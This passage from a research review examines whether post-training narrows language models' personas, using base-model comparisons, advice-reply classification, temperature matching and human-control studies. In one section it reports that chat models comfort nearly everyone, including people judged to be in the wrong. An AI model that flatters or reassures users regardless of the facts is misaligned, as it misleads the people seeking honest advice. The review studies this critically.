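Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (June 2026) reported in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that detailed personas "collapse" more in post-trained models than in base models. They began with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision-making style and background. Every persona answered the same questions about topics such as advertising, web design and lifestyle. The researchers recorded the activity in the network's final layer during each answer, averaged it into one list of numbers per persona, and calculated the average straight-line distance between the lists.

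| Model | Distance with two attributes | Distance with five attributes | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen-72B, post-trained | 14.38 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-90B, post-trained | 14.19 | 6.43 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 4.10 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 7.81 | 3.60 | 54% |

The percentages measure how much the personas converge as their descriptions gain attributes, not how similar they end up. The post-trained models show larger decreases in distance because their personas start much further apart, at two attributes. With all five attributes, their personas are about as far apart as the base models' or slightly further. If every persona kept traits of the Assistant, we would expect the post-trained models' personas to be closer together than the base models'.

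Distances inside two different networks are also hard to compare. If post-training doubled every activation in the final layer, every distance would double without any persona becoming more distinctive. The percentages avoid this problem, but they still depend on the starting distance.

The convergence in the base models suggests that the long description itself is part of the cause. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one trait in a full profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect on a base model's answers that it had alone. Each added attribute may therefore weaken the effect of the others.

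Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues also tested behaviour by checking whether pairs of demographic groups that disagree strongly in real surveys get very different simulated answers. Across three pairs of models and two sets of questions, the correlation between real and simulated disagreement was higher for the base model in five comparisons and tied in the sixth. But the best correlation was only 0.30, and most were negative. Post-training may have made the simulated groups slightly less accurate, but the base models' simulated groups were already inaccurate.

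### Advice that became more reassuring

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, offer better evidence about location because they sorted replies by approach. They collected 1,280 requests for advice on Reddit, along with replies that the community had selected, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answer the same requests. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, then judged how comforting or challenging each reply was and whether it respected the person's agency and the facts. These judgments placed each reply in one of five classes:

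- *Healer* replies comfort people and help them think for themselves.
- *Stoic* replies challenge people constructively.
- *Technician* replies give neutral, practical guidance.
- *Enabler* replies comfort people while accepting unsupported claims or bypassing their judgment.
- *Doomer* replies are harsh and offer no way forward.

Healer replies made up between 91.3% and 99.8% of each model's replies, compared with 46.2% of the human replies. The exact shares depend heavily on the judge, but under all three judges the models were far more reassuring than people. With Gemma-4-31B as judge, the models' shares were 55% to 79% and the human share was 14%. With Qwen3.5-27B, the models' shares were 65% to 92% and the human share was 15%.

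This differs from the clustering on the thirty forms because every request described a different situation. A settled character could comfort a grieving person and challenge somebody who had treated a friend badly. Only 7% of human replies to people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong were Healer replies. Even Gemini, the most flexible of the three models there, comforted 74% of these people. A character that reassures almost everybody would explain the models' replies, but so would a style of reply that raters reward in any situation.

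The companies don't publish base versions of these three models, so Kumar and colleagues traced the change in Olmo 3, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each stage of training. On 1,652 requests, GPT-5.4-nano classed 26.9% of the base model's replies as Healer. The share rose to 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 78.2% after preference training, then fell to 74.0% after reinforcement learning.

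The judges' labels all show the replies moving toward reassurance, but only GPT-5.4-nano's show them becoming less varied. By its labels, the effective number of classes, out of five, fell from 3.73 in the base model to 2.33 in the final one. The number rose from 2.48 to 3.01 by Gemma's labels and from 2.72 to 3.05 by Qwen's.

The GPT-5.4-nano figures also imply that Healer was not the base model's most common class. If it had been, with its share of 26.9%, the effective number of classes would have been at least 3.96, but it was only 3.73. Sharpening the overall shares would therefore have favoured another class, so the move to Healer looks more like a new speaker or a rewarded style. But sharpening would act on each request separately, so it could still have made Healer the most common class overall if Healer narrowly led on most requests and another class dominated the rest. Sampling the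 base model many times on each request would show whether this was the case.

The base model's varied replies were not necessarily good advice. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the final Olmo model on the human replies, the effective number of classes rose to between 4.08 and 4.40, about the same as for people. But where the human reply was Stoic, 57% to 68% of the fine-tuned models' replies were Doomer. Experienced advice-givers ranked each fine-tuned model above the original in only about a quarter of comparisons.

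### When during training do replies narrow?

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows three versions of Olmo 3 that share a base model. *Think* is trained to reason at length before answering, *Instruct* is trained to answer directly, and *RL-Zero* is trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning or preference training first. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt in 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows how much each stage changed that distance, as a percentage of the base model's.

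| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Fine-tuning probably narrowed Think so much because its training examples came from only two other language models. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the narrowed Think model but used answers from more sources, and it restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Supervised fine-tuning seems to reproduce whatever variety its examples have, which agrees with the earlier finding that it has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's output.

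Post-trained models often varied more in wording than their base models but less in meaning. For short stories, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A study that only counts repeated phrases could miss this narrowing.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on six tasks where a program can check the answers, counting only correct ones. 83% of the loss remained on the task of following precise formatting instructions, but less than 10% remained on one set of programming problems. Personality questionnaires have no correct answers, but a base model can still give irrelevant or garbled ones, and training it to stop would look like a loss of personality.

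Karouzos and colleagues also found that a model with little variety on one task tended to have little on the others, as expected if compression is general. Xiao and colleagues found no such consistency between personality items and moral dilemmas, where models answered as assigned personas and had to choose from fixed options. Narrowing may therefore be fairly general in free text without extending to rating scales.

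Model size also seems to affect how much each stage of training narrows the output. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, the effective number of tokens a model chooses from at each step. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%.

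### A test for sharpening

Knowing which stage narrowed the answers doesn't explain how it did so. Zhou and colleagues ran experiments that allow a more direct test. They asked models to choose between two answers, A and B, as a person with some attribute, such as a high or low tolerance for risk. For each prompt they recorded the log odds, log[p(A)/p(B)]. The persona effect is the change in the log odds when only the attribute changes.

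If post-training raises every probability to the power γ, it multiplies every log odds by γ, and therefore every persona effect as well:

new effect = γ × old effect

A reward that favours answer A whoever is speaking would add the same amount to the log odds for both personas, so it would cancel out of the difference between them. Under pure sharpening, a single multiplier should therefore describe how all the persona effects change, even if the model has also come to prefer different answers. Selecting a character would usually change the effects unevenly. For example, an Assistant might pay more attention to a person's occupation and less to their gender.

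Zhou and colleagues tested this on 57 attributes in three model families with published checkpoints. The best single multiplier left 22% to 31% of the error from assuming no change for the step from supervised fine-tuning to preference training, and 63% to 97% for the step from the base model to supervised fine-tuning. In Olmo 3, fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

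So preference training changed persona effects roughly as sharpening would, provided the multiplier was above one, while supervised fine-tuning rearranged them. This is consistent with fine-tuning changing how the model treats different speakers and preference training exaggerating the result. The contrast could partly arise because smaller changes are easier to describe with a single multiplier, but the two stages changed Olmo 3's persona effects by similar amounts, and the contrast was clearest in that model. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the test covers only choices between two answers.

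### Can a few opening words narrow a base model?

A base model's output can narrow without further training. Yang and colleagues had the base model Llama-3-70B write answers to ordinary user requests. Whenever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability, a much smaller chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, supplied a single word. Most of these interventions came near the beginning of an answer, and the base model's branching factor fell quickly afterwards. They conclude that post-training mainly steers a model toward stock openings such as "Sure", which lead to predictable text that the base model could already produce.

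Under the persona-mixture account, an opening like this is strong evidence that a helpful assistant is writing, so the model gives more weight to that speaker, whose next words are easier to predict than an unknown author's. *The Assistant Axis* reports a related internal pattern in base models, linked to helpful people such as consultants and coaches. On this account, much of a chat model's narrowness comes from the kind of speaker it simulates, and post-training didn't have to narrow the choice of every word separately.

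But almost any informative opening should make the rest of a text more predictable. "Preheat the oven" narrows what comes next at least as much as "Sure" does. The method also replaces the base model's choices at the points where it was least certain, which may lower the branching factor by itself. A better control would add equally informative words that an irritable reviewer or a sports commentator might use. If these narrowed the output just as much, the effect would have little to do with assistants.

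The experiment also measured only predictability. Adding the same opening to a personality questionnaire would show whether the base model's scores move toward the chat model's. If they did, the character would already be available in the base model, and post-training would mostly have made it the default.

### Giving both models a fair prompt

Most comparisons change the prompt as well as the model. Kumar and colleagues gave Olmo's base model a page with the labels "Question" and "Answer" and gave the later checkpoints a chat template. Kang and colleagues ended the base model's prompt with the next speaker's name but told the chat models to simulate a user. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compares four stages of OLMo 2, with plain text for the base model and their own templates for the later stages.

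Yun and colleagues made chat models' replies more varied just by removing the chat template, so part of the apparent effect of post-training may come from the format. A fairer comparison would test both the base model and the chat model with and without the template, to show how much of the difference remains when the format is the same.

Another option is to use a prompt format that suits both models. Zhou and colleagues used one completion template for all their models. It gave four worked examples, balanced to avoid favouring A or B, and then a short description of a person, a situation and the two options. A base model can continue this pattern without having been trained to follow instructions. Their finding that training changed some persona effects more than others also held for Olmo 3 in a chat format.

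Using the same template for both models doesn't remove the influence of wording. Zhou and colleagues estimated how training changed each persona effect, then reworded the prompts for six model pairs. In all six, the original estimates predicted answers to the new wording less well than estimates made with that wording did. The loss was often smaller when only the worked examples changed. The result of a comparison based on one phrasing may therefore reflect the phrasing more than post-training, so researchers should repeat the comparison with several phrasings.

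### Is the base model's variety real?

Xiao and colleagues warned that a base model may ignore an instruction such as "You are a shy accountant" and carry on with something else. Its answers may then look varied, but we can't learn anything about shy accountants from them. It is also hard to tell whether the answers vary because the model didn't follow the instruction or because it has no Assistant.

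Kang and colleagues' *tandem* models give some idea of how much of the base model's variety consists of poor replies. The base model writes several candidates, and a post-trained model picks one without changing it. With Qwen3-14B, the Vendi score on Reddit was 6.3 for the base model, 3.3 for the post-trained model, and 5.6 when the post-trained model chose among the base model's candidates. Filtering removed only about a quarter of the difference, so most of the extra variety remained in the replies the post-trained model picked. Some of those replies may still have been poor, since it had to pick one each time.

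Multiple-choice questions create another kind of false variety, because language models' survey answers depend partly on the order of the options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner examined this problem in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024). For example, a base model with no opinion might pick whichever option comes first 80% of the time. Its answers would split evenly, like those of a divided public, if the experimenter shuffled the options, but would seem to show a firm view if the order never changed.

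Asking each question with the answers in both orders can separate an opinion from a preference for the first position. If the log odds are the sum of the two, the position preference counts for an answer in one order and against it in the other, so averaging the log odds across both orders cancels it. Zhou and colleagues checked reversed orders, and their main result for Olmo 3 held. A questionnaire study should do the same before treating a base model's spread as evidence of many speakers. For a five-point scale, this means also running it from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

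A backstory can give a base model a persona without an instruction. In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) has base models respond to open prompts such as "Tell me about yourself" and then places the resulting life story before a survey, so that the survey becomes the next part of a document by that person. Base models with these stories matched the answers in a large Pew Research Center survey more closely than models with other kinds of persona description.

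Giving the same stories to the matching chat model would help answer this question. If the Assistant character influences the chat model's answers, they should shift from the base model's in the same direction whoever the story is about. However, the stories must not come only from people whose stories a chat model would accept. For some of the longer stories, Kang used an instruction-tuned model to reject inconsistent drafts, which could remove odd but realistic people before the comparison.

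### When the base model isn't purely a base model

The comparison also assumes that the base model has not learned to be an assistant, which is increasingly doubtful. Web pages now contain many conversations with chatbots, and developers often add instructions and model-written answers late in pre-training. Olmo 3's base model, for example, was trained on 6 trillion tokens of general text and then on 100 billion tokens of a more selective mixture that includes instruction-following examples and step-by-step reasoning traces.

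If such a base model gives calm, helpful answers, a researcher might attribute the cluster to ordinary human writing when the developer's chosen examples produced it. The effect of post-training also looks too small, because some of the training has already happened. Contaminated base models are therefore unlikely to explain the large gaps that Kang and colleagues found.

Arcee AI saved its Trinity-Large-TrueBase checkpoint before adding instruction data and before the final phase of pre-training, in which developers gradually reduce the size of each adjustment to the network. The company also published the finished base model and a chat version. Giving all three the same questionnaire would show whether a cluster came from the ordinary text, the late additions to pre-training, or post-training. Even TrueBase may have learned from chatbot transcripts on the web, so a cluster in its answers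 would not necessarily come from human writing.

### Comparing models at equal entropy

If post-training only sharpened the base model's distribution of answers, raising the temperature should undo the sharpening. Researchers can test this by raising the chat model's temperature until its answers are as unpredictable as the base model's (that is, have the same entropy), then comparing which answers are common in each.

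In the earlier example of blended speakers A and B, the base model agrees with a statement 42% of the time. Sharpening each answer with an exponent of 7 lowers this to 9%, and sampling at a temperature of 7 brings it back to 42%. A model that has selected speaker A agrees 90% of the time. At a temperature of about 6.8, it has the same entropy as the base model but agrees 58% of the time. No temperature can bring it below 50%, because temperature changes the strength of a preference without reversing it.

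This works best for single ratings. In longer text, raising the temperature affects the choice of every word and can produce nonsense before it restores any lost ideas. Murthy and colleagues found that trying to add variety through temperature and prompts often led to incoherent answers.

Zhou and colleagues did something similar with survey questions, although they matched the models to human answers rather than to the base model. In six of eight comparisons, the post-trained model was more sensitive to personas but fitted Americans' answers less well. They then chose one temperature for each model to fit the human answers as closely as possible. Before this adjustment, using the more sensitive model added as much as 1.41 nats of prediction error. Afterward, it added 0.005 nats or less in every comparison.

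The post-trained models' extra error was therefore mostly overconfidence, as the compression reading predicts. But the adjustment could have hidden differences between the models by pushing them all toward an even split. On a separate set of survey questions, the adjusted models got only 12% to 29% of the way from a 50/50 guess to the human answers.

Changing the temperature can't correct a model that reverses the difference between two groups, for example by showing more support for a policy among older people than younger people when the opposite is true. On that separate set of questions, the post-trained models got the direction right 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 95% agreement between two halves of the human sample. The base models did about as badly, at 54% to 70%, and post-training made a clear difference only in Llama 3.1, where it helped. Most of these errors therefore seem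 to predate assistant training.

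## What does a human control show, and what makes it a fair one?

Comparing a chat model with its base model can show when its answers became so similar, but not whether they are more similar than a person's would be. To judge that, we need people's answers to the same questions. But human answers vary for several reasons, and the same model can look extremely narrow by one human standard and normal by another.

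### Which human variation should count?

Most studies compare a model with many people who each answered once, as themselves. The variation between those people is the right standard for a model that is supposed to stand in for a population, but not for one playing a single character, because one person isn't expected to hold the range of opinions found among a thousand people.

If one simulated character filled in all thirty forms, the forms should differ about as much as thirty forms filled in by one real person. The matching human comparison is therefore within-person variation, which researchers estimate by giving the same people the same test again.

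A chat model also answers in a role, that of a helpful assistant. A *same-role control* gives many people that role. If a hundred people in the role answered a request as similarly as a hundred models did, the role alone could explain the similarity, without any character stored in the network or any general loss of variety.

### How much does one person vary?

Suppose an item has a standard deviation of s across people on a single occasion. Some of this spread comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest from fluctuations in each person's answers. The retest reliability r is the correlation between people's answers on two occasions. If the fluctuations are independent and equally large for everyone, r is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences. One person's own standard deviation is then

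s × √(1 − r)

With s = 1.1 and r = 0.7, this comes to about 0.60. A model whose answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 has 27% of the population's spread but half of one person's. The corresponding variance ratios are 0.07 and 0.25.

Real retest correlations can be lower than 0.7. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used a dataset in which 2,058 people answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Across 49 of these questions, the retest correlation was 0.612, so one person's standard deviation was about 62% of the population's. In the example, one person's standard deviation would then be 0.69, and the model's would be 44% of that. But many of the 49 questions came from small experiments, and answers to personality items may be steadier.

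Trait scores are steadier than single answers because they average many items. The Mainz researchers considered a retest correlation of 0.88 comparable to the usual figures for people. If that is right, the standard deviation of one person's trait scores is about 35% of the population's (√(1 − 0.88)). In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-4o's Big Five scores had 31% to 44% of the human spread, depending on the trait. By that standard, GPT-4o varied about as much as one person retaking the questionnaire, so its narrow spread needs no special explanation. GPT-5, at 22% to 41%, was somewhat steadier than a person on most traits, and GPT-3.5-turbo, at 12% to 23%, was unusually steady.

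A person's second test also differs from a new session with a model, because the model has no memory of the first session. People may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which makes them look steadier. But their opinions and moods can also change over four weeks, which makes them look less steady.

Practice also affects the comparison between people and models. In *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning*, Bombach, Lakshmanan and Ragni (2026) reanalysed the answers of 100 people who solved 64 logic puzzles twice, a week apart. They measured the distance between two sets of answers by comparing features of the conclusions, such as whether each was positive or negative. On average, a person's second set was about 9.0 units from their own first set and 11.5 units from somebody else's, so people differed from themselves almost four-fifths as much as from one another.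 Many people did better the second time, even though nobody had told them which answers were right, so part of the change was improvement of a kind that a model can't make between separate sessions.

### People writing as the assistant

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of people and models in the same role. It tested 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 235 billion parameters, on 30 open-ended prompts in each of 13 languages. Each model wrote 50 replies to every prompt at a temperature of 1, and about three people also replied to each prompt.

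Similarity between replies was measured with embeddings, as in the original Artificial Hivemind study. Two replies from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for two replies from different models and 0.657 for two replies from different people.

The human replies came from OpenAssistant, a project in which more than 13,000 volunteers wrote both sides of conversations between a user and an AI. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of the dataset. Under the project's guidelines, volunteers who chose to reply as the assistant had to be polite and friendly, keep a consistent style and tone, and warn users about risky subjects. If a user asked the assistant for an opinion, they had to present at least two common viewpoints without adopting either. Davey and colleagues used the second version, which presumably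 came from the same procedure.

This makes the study close to a same-role control, although Davey and colleagues don't present it as one. The fairest comparison is between the similarity of replies from different models (0.750) and from different people (0.657), because both pair replies from different writers who are all playing an assistant. The gap of 0.093 suggests that a general description of the job doesn't make people's replies as similar as the models'. The models may share a more specific character than the guidelines describe, or their output may have narrowed.

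The larger gap, between 0.857 and 0.657, is harder to interpret. A little over half of it appears only because all 50 replies come from one model. One volunteer who answered the same request 50 times might repeat the same points just as often, but nobody has collected such replies. Davey and colleagues compare one model with several people because a person hears from many other people but may consult the same model every day. That is a good reason for studying how models affect public discussion this way, but the comparison doesn't help to decide whether a model is simulating a character.

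To check whether the gap depended on their measure, the researchers tried two other embedding models and calculated what share of the four-character sequences in two replies appeared in both.

| Measure of similarity | Same model | Different people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.857 | 0.657 | 0.200 |
| BGE-M3 embeddings | 0.870 | 0.727 | 0.143 |
| BGE-M3, first 500 characters | 0.857 | 0.723 | 0.134 |
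| Qwen3 embeddings | 0.866 | 0.666 | 0.200 |
| Shared character sequences | 0.275 | 0.133 | 0.141 |
| Shared sequences, first 500 characters | 0.268 | 0.130 | 0.138 |

The gap was positive in all 13 languages on every measure, but these checks cover only repeated replies from one model. The researchers compared different models using only the original embeddings, so that comparison, which matters most for the same-role question, has been tested less.

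The 500-character limit is a crude correction for length. The models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers, averaging 2,337 characters against 585. The limit cut short 80% of the models' replies but only 38% of the human ones, so many comparisons were between the opening of a model's reply and a complete human answer. Openings may also be the most formulaic part of a chat model's reply. Asking the models for short replies would be fairer, since in 63% of the model-prompt combinations, none of the 50 replies was as short as a typical human one.

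Basque was the exception when Davey and colleagues compared different models. People's replies in Basque were more alike than the models' replies. The same-model gap was also smallest in Basque, at 0.076. The models were not necessarily more creative in Basque, because the smallest Gemma models produced incoherent strings of characters in some languages, and two such strings can be very dissimilar.

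The better a model translated from English into a language, the more alike its replies in that language were, relative to people's replies. This held even after the researchers excluded cases in which a model often replied in the wrong language. The result fits the compression reading if better training in a language also sharpens the output more. But a model that knows a language better may also stay in character better in it, so the result doesn't favour either reading.

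### Another shared role

People given the same role can play it very differently. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people comforted a simulated partner who had, for example, lost a job or a relative. A language model scored how well each person encouraged the partner to talk, acknowledged their feelings and avoided unwanted advice. Before any coaching, the scores ranged from −11 to 12, with a standard deviation of 4.1.

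People wrote 16,975 messages, and 97.5% of them were unique. This is a weak measure of variety, because even a repetitive model seldom writes exactly the same message twice. The spread in scores is more informative, and suggests that people can play the role of a sympathetic listener well or badly. A model trained to be helpful would probably avoid playing it badly, so its replies would vary less partly because it makes fewer mistakes.

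### Synthetic respondents and the people they copy

Another kind of control matches each simulated person to a real one. *Answering the persona, not the person* did this by basing its 14,000 synthetic respondents on European Social Survey participants, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts about one participant: their country, nine circumstances such as age, health and household income, and 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered the 15 attitude questions as that person.

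The researchers used regression to estimate how well the 31 facts predicted the answers. R² is the share of a group's own variance that the facts predict. To put people and models on the same scale, they multiplied it by the variance ratio:

persona-explained variance = R² × (variance of model answers / variance of human answers)

The table averages the results over the 15 questions, which is why multiplying the first two rows doesn't give exactly the third.

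| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| R² | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Persona-explained variance | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remaining variance | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

The study calls this pattern *over-determination*, because the persona determines the model's answer far more than the real person's. This differs from a general loss of variety. If GPT-5-mini had moved every human answer closer to the average, R² would have stayed at 0.192 and the persona-explained variance would have fallen to about 0.12. Instead it rose to 0.468. The model exaggerated the differences between personas while removing most of the differences between people who fit the same description.

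On some questions, the models' answers varied more than people's. On whether children should learn obedience, the persona-explained variance was about 1.22 for both models, more than the total variance of the human answers. But on interest in politics, Gemini answered "quite interested" for 80% of personas and GPT-5-mini for 89%, while only 33% of people chose that answer. A single variance ratio for a whole survey can therefore hide both the questions where models vary too much and those where they vary too little.

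Sharpening can nevertheless produce over-determination. Imagine two equally large groups, one in which 60% of people agree with a statement and one in which 40% do. Group membership explains only 4% of the variance in their answers. If a model raises each group's probabilities to the 7th power and renormalizes them, 94% of the first group and 6% of the second agree. Membership now explains 79% of the variance, while the total variance is unchanged. The population still looks divided, but nearly everyone within each group gives the same answer. Over-determination therefore rules out a uniform shrinking of the answers, but not a compression of each persona's answers.

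Gemini ran at a temperature of 0, where it always selects the most likely token, which should remove nearly all random variation between runs. GPT-5-mini ran at its fixed temperature of 1 yet had less remaining variance, so temperature can't fully explain the pattern.

To measure how much GPT-5-mini varies between runs, the researchers had it answer three times for each of 1,000 personas, in separate sessions. The variance between runs was 0.098 of the human variance. They compare this with the 0.808 that the persona leaves unexplained in people and conclude that repeated runs recover only 12% of it. This comparison is right if each run is supposed to pick a different person who fits the description. If the model has instead settled on one such person, we should compare it with a person who takes the survey again. In retest data from Ahn and colleagues, that person's variance is about 0.39.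 GPT-5-mini has about a quarter of this variance, or half the standard deviation, so its answers look narrow even for one person. The estimate is rough because the two datasets used different people and questions.

A further experiment removed the three most informative facts for each question from another random sample of 1,000 personas. If GPT-5-mini were picking people who fit each description, this shouldn't have changed the overall mix of answers. A vaguer description fits a wider range of people, so the answers for each persona should vary more, offsetting the smaller differences between personas. Instead, the model fell back on a typical answer more often. The variance ratio fell from 0.61 to 0.43, and the share of the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%.

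The model also relied on different facts from those that predict people's answers. How much a persona cared about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change, compared with 25% in people's. For people, the best predictor was the country they lived in. This reliance on a few values may help explain why the models' answers had only about five effective dimensions, while people's had nearly ten.

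The researchers measured effective dimensionality from the correlations between the 15 answers, using (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. This equals 15 if the answers are uncorrelated and 1 if they are all perfectly correlated. Lower overall variance doesn't by itself reduce the measure, because it is based on correlations. The researchers asked the models each question in a separate session, so the models had no earlier answers to stay consistent with. The human participants answered all the questions in one survey and could remember their earlier answers.

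But the tasks still differed, because the participants gave their own opinions while the models answered as a stranger described by a list of facts. A person asked to answer as a 47-year-old Polish woman who values tradition would probably also exaggerate the importance of tradition. The same-role control for this study would be people playing the same personas from the same lists. Without it, we can't tell how much of the over-determination comes from language models and how much comes from playing a stranger.

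### When the average answer is enough

A model can match many people's answers fairly well without simulating any of them. Ahn and colleagues therefore split each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The item mean is the average human answer to the question. The person signal is a person's lasting tendency to answer higher or lower than others across all questions. The person-by-item signal is a person's lasting view on one particular question. For example, someone who trusts most institutions may have long distrusted the police. Noise is whatever changes when the same person answers again.

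In the retest data, the person-by-item signal made up 54.8% of the variance around the item means, noise 38.8% and the person signal 6.4%. People's lasting differences were therefore mostly specific to particular questions. Language models given a description of each person recovered about a tenth of the person-by-item signal, while the person's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

Across four datasets, predicting the average human answer for everybody was 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100 more accurate than using a language model's simulation of each person. Ahn and colleagues call such models "item-mean surrogates". GPT-5-mini was similar in the European survey, where it seemed able to predict what people like the participant usually say but not what that participant would say.

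This limits what a match in spread can show. In one dataset, fine-tuning a model on human answers raised the standard deviation of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human figure, but the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the human variance. The added variation did not bring the model closer to how particular people answered particular questions. Randomly swapping answers to each question between simulated people would also leave the spread on every question unchanged while destroying any resemblance to individuals.

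The groups that people's answers place them in may be just as hard to reproduce. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built personas from the earlier survey answers of Dutch respondents. They clustered the respondents by their later answers, did the same with the personas, and compared the two groupings using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. On surveys about lasting traits and attitudes, the score was at most 0.011 in every setting but one, where it was 0.133. Carpi and De Vincenzo similarly suggest that assigned personas may make personality scores more varied while distorting how the traits relate to one another.

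It is less clear whether any of this applies to the Assistant, since there is no real person whose answers it should match. But the same distinction helps in reading the thirty forms. A character should have lasting views on particular questions that set it apart from the average helpful respondent. If a model only gives the answers such a respondent usually would, the forms give little evidence that it has a character of its own.

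### What must an identical pipeline hold constant?

In the Mainz study, 70 people and seven chatbots (two ChatGPT models, Llama-3, Gemma, Gemini, Phi-3 and Orca-2) completed the same questionnaires on the Big Five, self-esteem and narcissism. Nautilus reports that the chatbots described themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than the people did. So the questionnaires alone don't explain the chatbots' friendly profile. However, people and models may take the same test under different conditions.

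The study is more useful for locating the cluster than for measuring its width. A standard deviation estimated from seven chatbots is typically off by nearly 30%, compared with about 8% for one estimated from 70 people. The people also answered as themselves, with different lives, while most of the chatbots had probably learned to be some kind of assistant. Nautilus mentions the next-day retest for only one chatbot, so the high consistency may not hold for the other six.

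People and chatbots also wrote short descriptions of themselves in German. Ten people and six chatbots then judged each author's personality and guessed whether the author was human. The human judges guessed correctly about 83% of the time and the chatbots 67%. People did worse at this when the researchers matched the texts for length, so they had partly relied on the chatbots writing more. A judge of variety or personality may also be reacting to length.

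The table lists conditions that an identical pipeline should hold constant, and how a mismatch in each can mislead.

| Condition | Example of a mismatch | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Role | People answer as themselves, models as an assistant | Creates a gap, because people bring different lives and opinions |
| Instructions | Only one side receives rules about tone or viewpoint | Makes that side's answers more alike |
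| Format | People see the whole questionnaire, models one item at a time | Lets people keep their answers consistent, which may hide a gap in how closely answers correlate |
| Length | Models write four times as much | Can create or hide a gap, depending on the similarity measure |
| Judge | A language model scores everybody's prose | Can miss variety in one side's style |
| Number of samples | Three human answers and 50 from a model | Can create or hide a gap, depending on the statistic |
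| Memory | People retake a test, models start a fresh session | Makes people look steadier and may hide a gap |
| Sampling settings | The model runs at a temperature of 0 | Creates a gap, because random variation nearly disappears |

The number of samples can change how varied a group appears. Suppose people and models each give five equally common answers, so the effective number of answers is 5 for both. A random set of 50 answers would score about 4.8 on average, but a set of three would score only 2.4, since three answers can cover at most three categories. Comparing three people with 50 runs of a model would therefore make people look half as varied. Measures that pool all the text and count distinct phrases can make the larger sample look less varied instead, because phrases repeat more often in a larger pool. Davey and colleagues avoided both problems by averaging similarity over pairs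 of replies. The result is the same on average for three replies as for 50, although it is less precise for three.

A fair human control needs the same kind of respondents on both sides, as well as the same number. Jia and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 each question 500 times without a persona, to match the number of Dutch respondents. This gave them the baseline they needed to measure how much the personas improved the mix of answers. But 500 sessions with one model are 500 retests of a single respondent, so comparing them with 500 people can't show whether the model's answers vary less than one person's would on retesting.

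The judge should be checked on human texts as well as model texts. In the advice study, the three judges disagreed widely about how many human replies were reassuring. Having each judge score the same replies again would show how much of the variation comes from the judge.

People and models given identical wording may still be answering different questions. Zierahn and colleagues ask whether Big Five questionnaires, developed for people, describe language models at all. A person answers an item about enjoying parties from memory, while a model may be working out what an assistant should say. If every model then picks the same safe answer, the answers cluster partly because the question doesn't apply to models.

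A same-role control could help here, because people playing an AI assistant would face the same awkward item. Nobody seems to have studied how people fill in a personality questionnaire in that role. The OpenAssistant guidelines could serve as their instructions, but might themselves make the answers cluster. Kilcher and colleagues report that volunteers had to tell insistent users that the assistant has no personal opinions by default. People who followed that rule on an attitude questionnaire might all choose the midpoint of every scale, and their answers would then be even more tightly clustered than the models'.

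## What do fine-tuning and internal measurements add?

Comparisons with base models and with people use a model's answers without changing the model. Researchers can also directly change one trait of a network, which they can't do to a person, and see how its other traits respond. This is more informative than finding another tight cluster of answers, because only the simulated-character reading predicts that the other traits will shift to match.

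The character reading even suggests how large the shifts should be. If two traits correlate at r among people, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, then

expected change in trait 2 = r × (s₂/s₁) × change in trait 1

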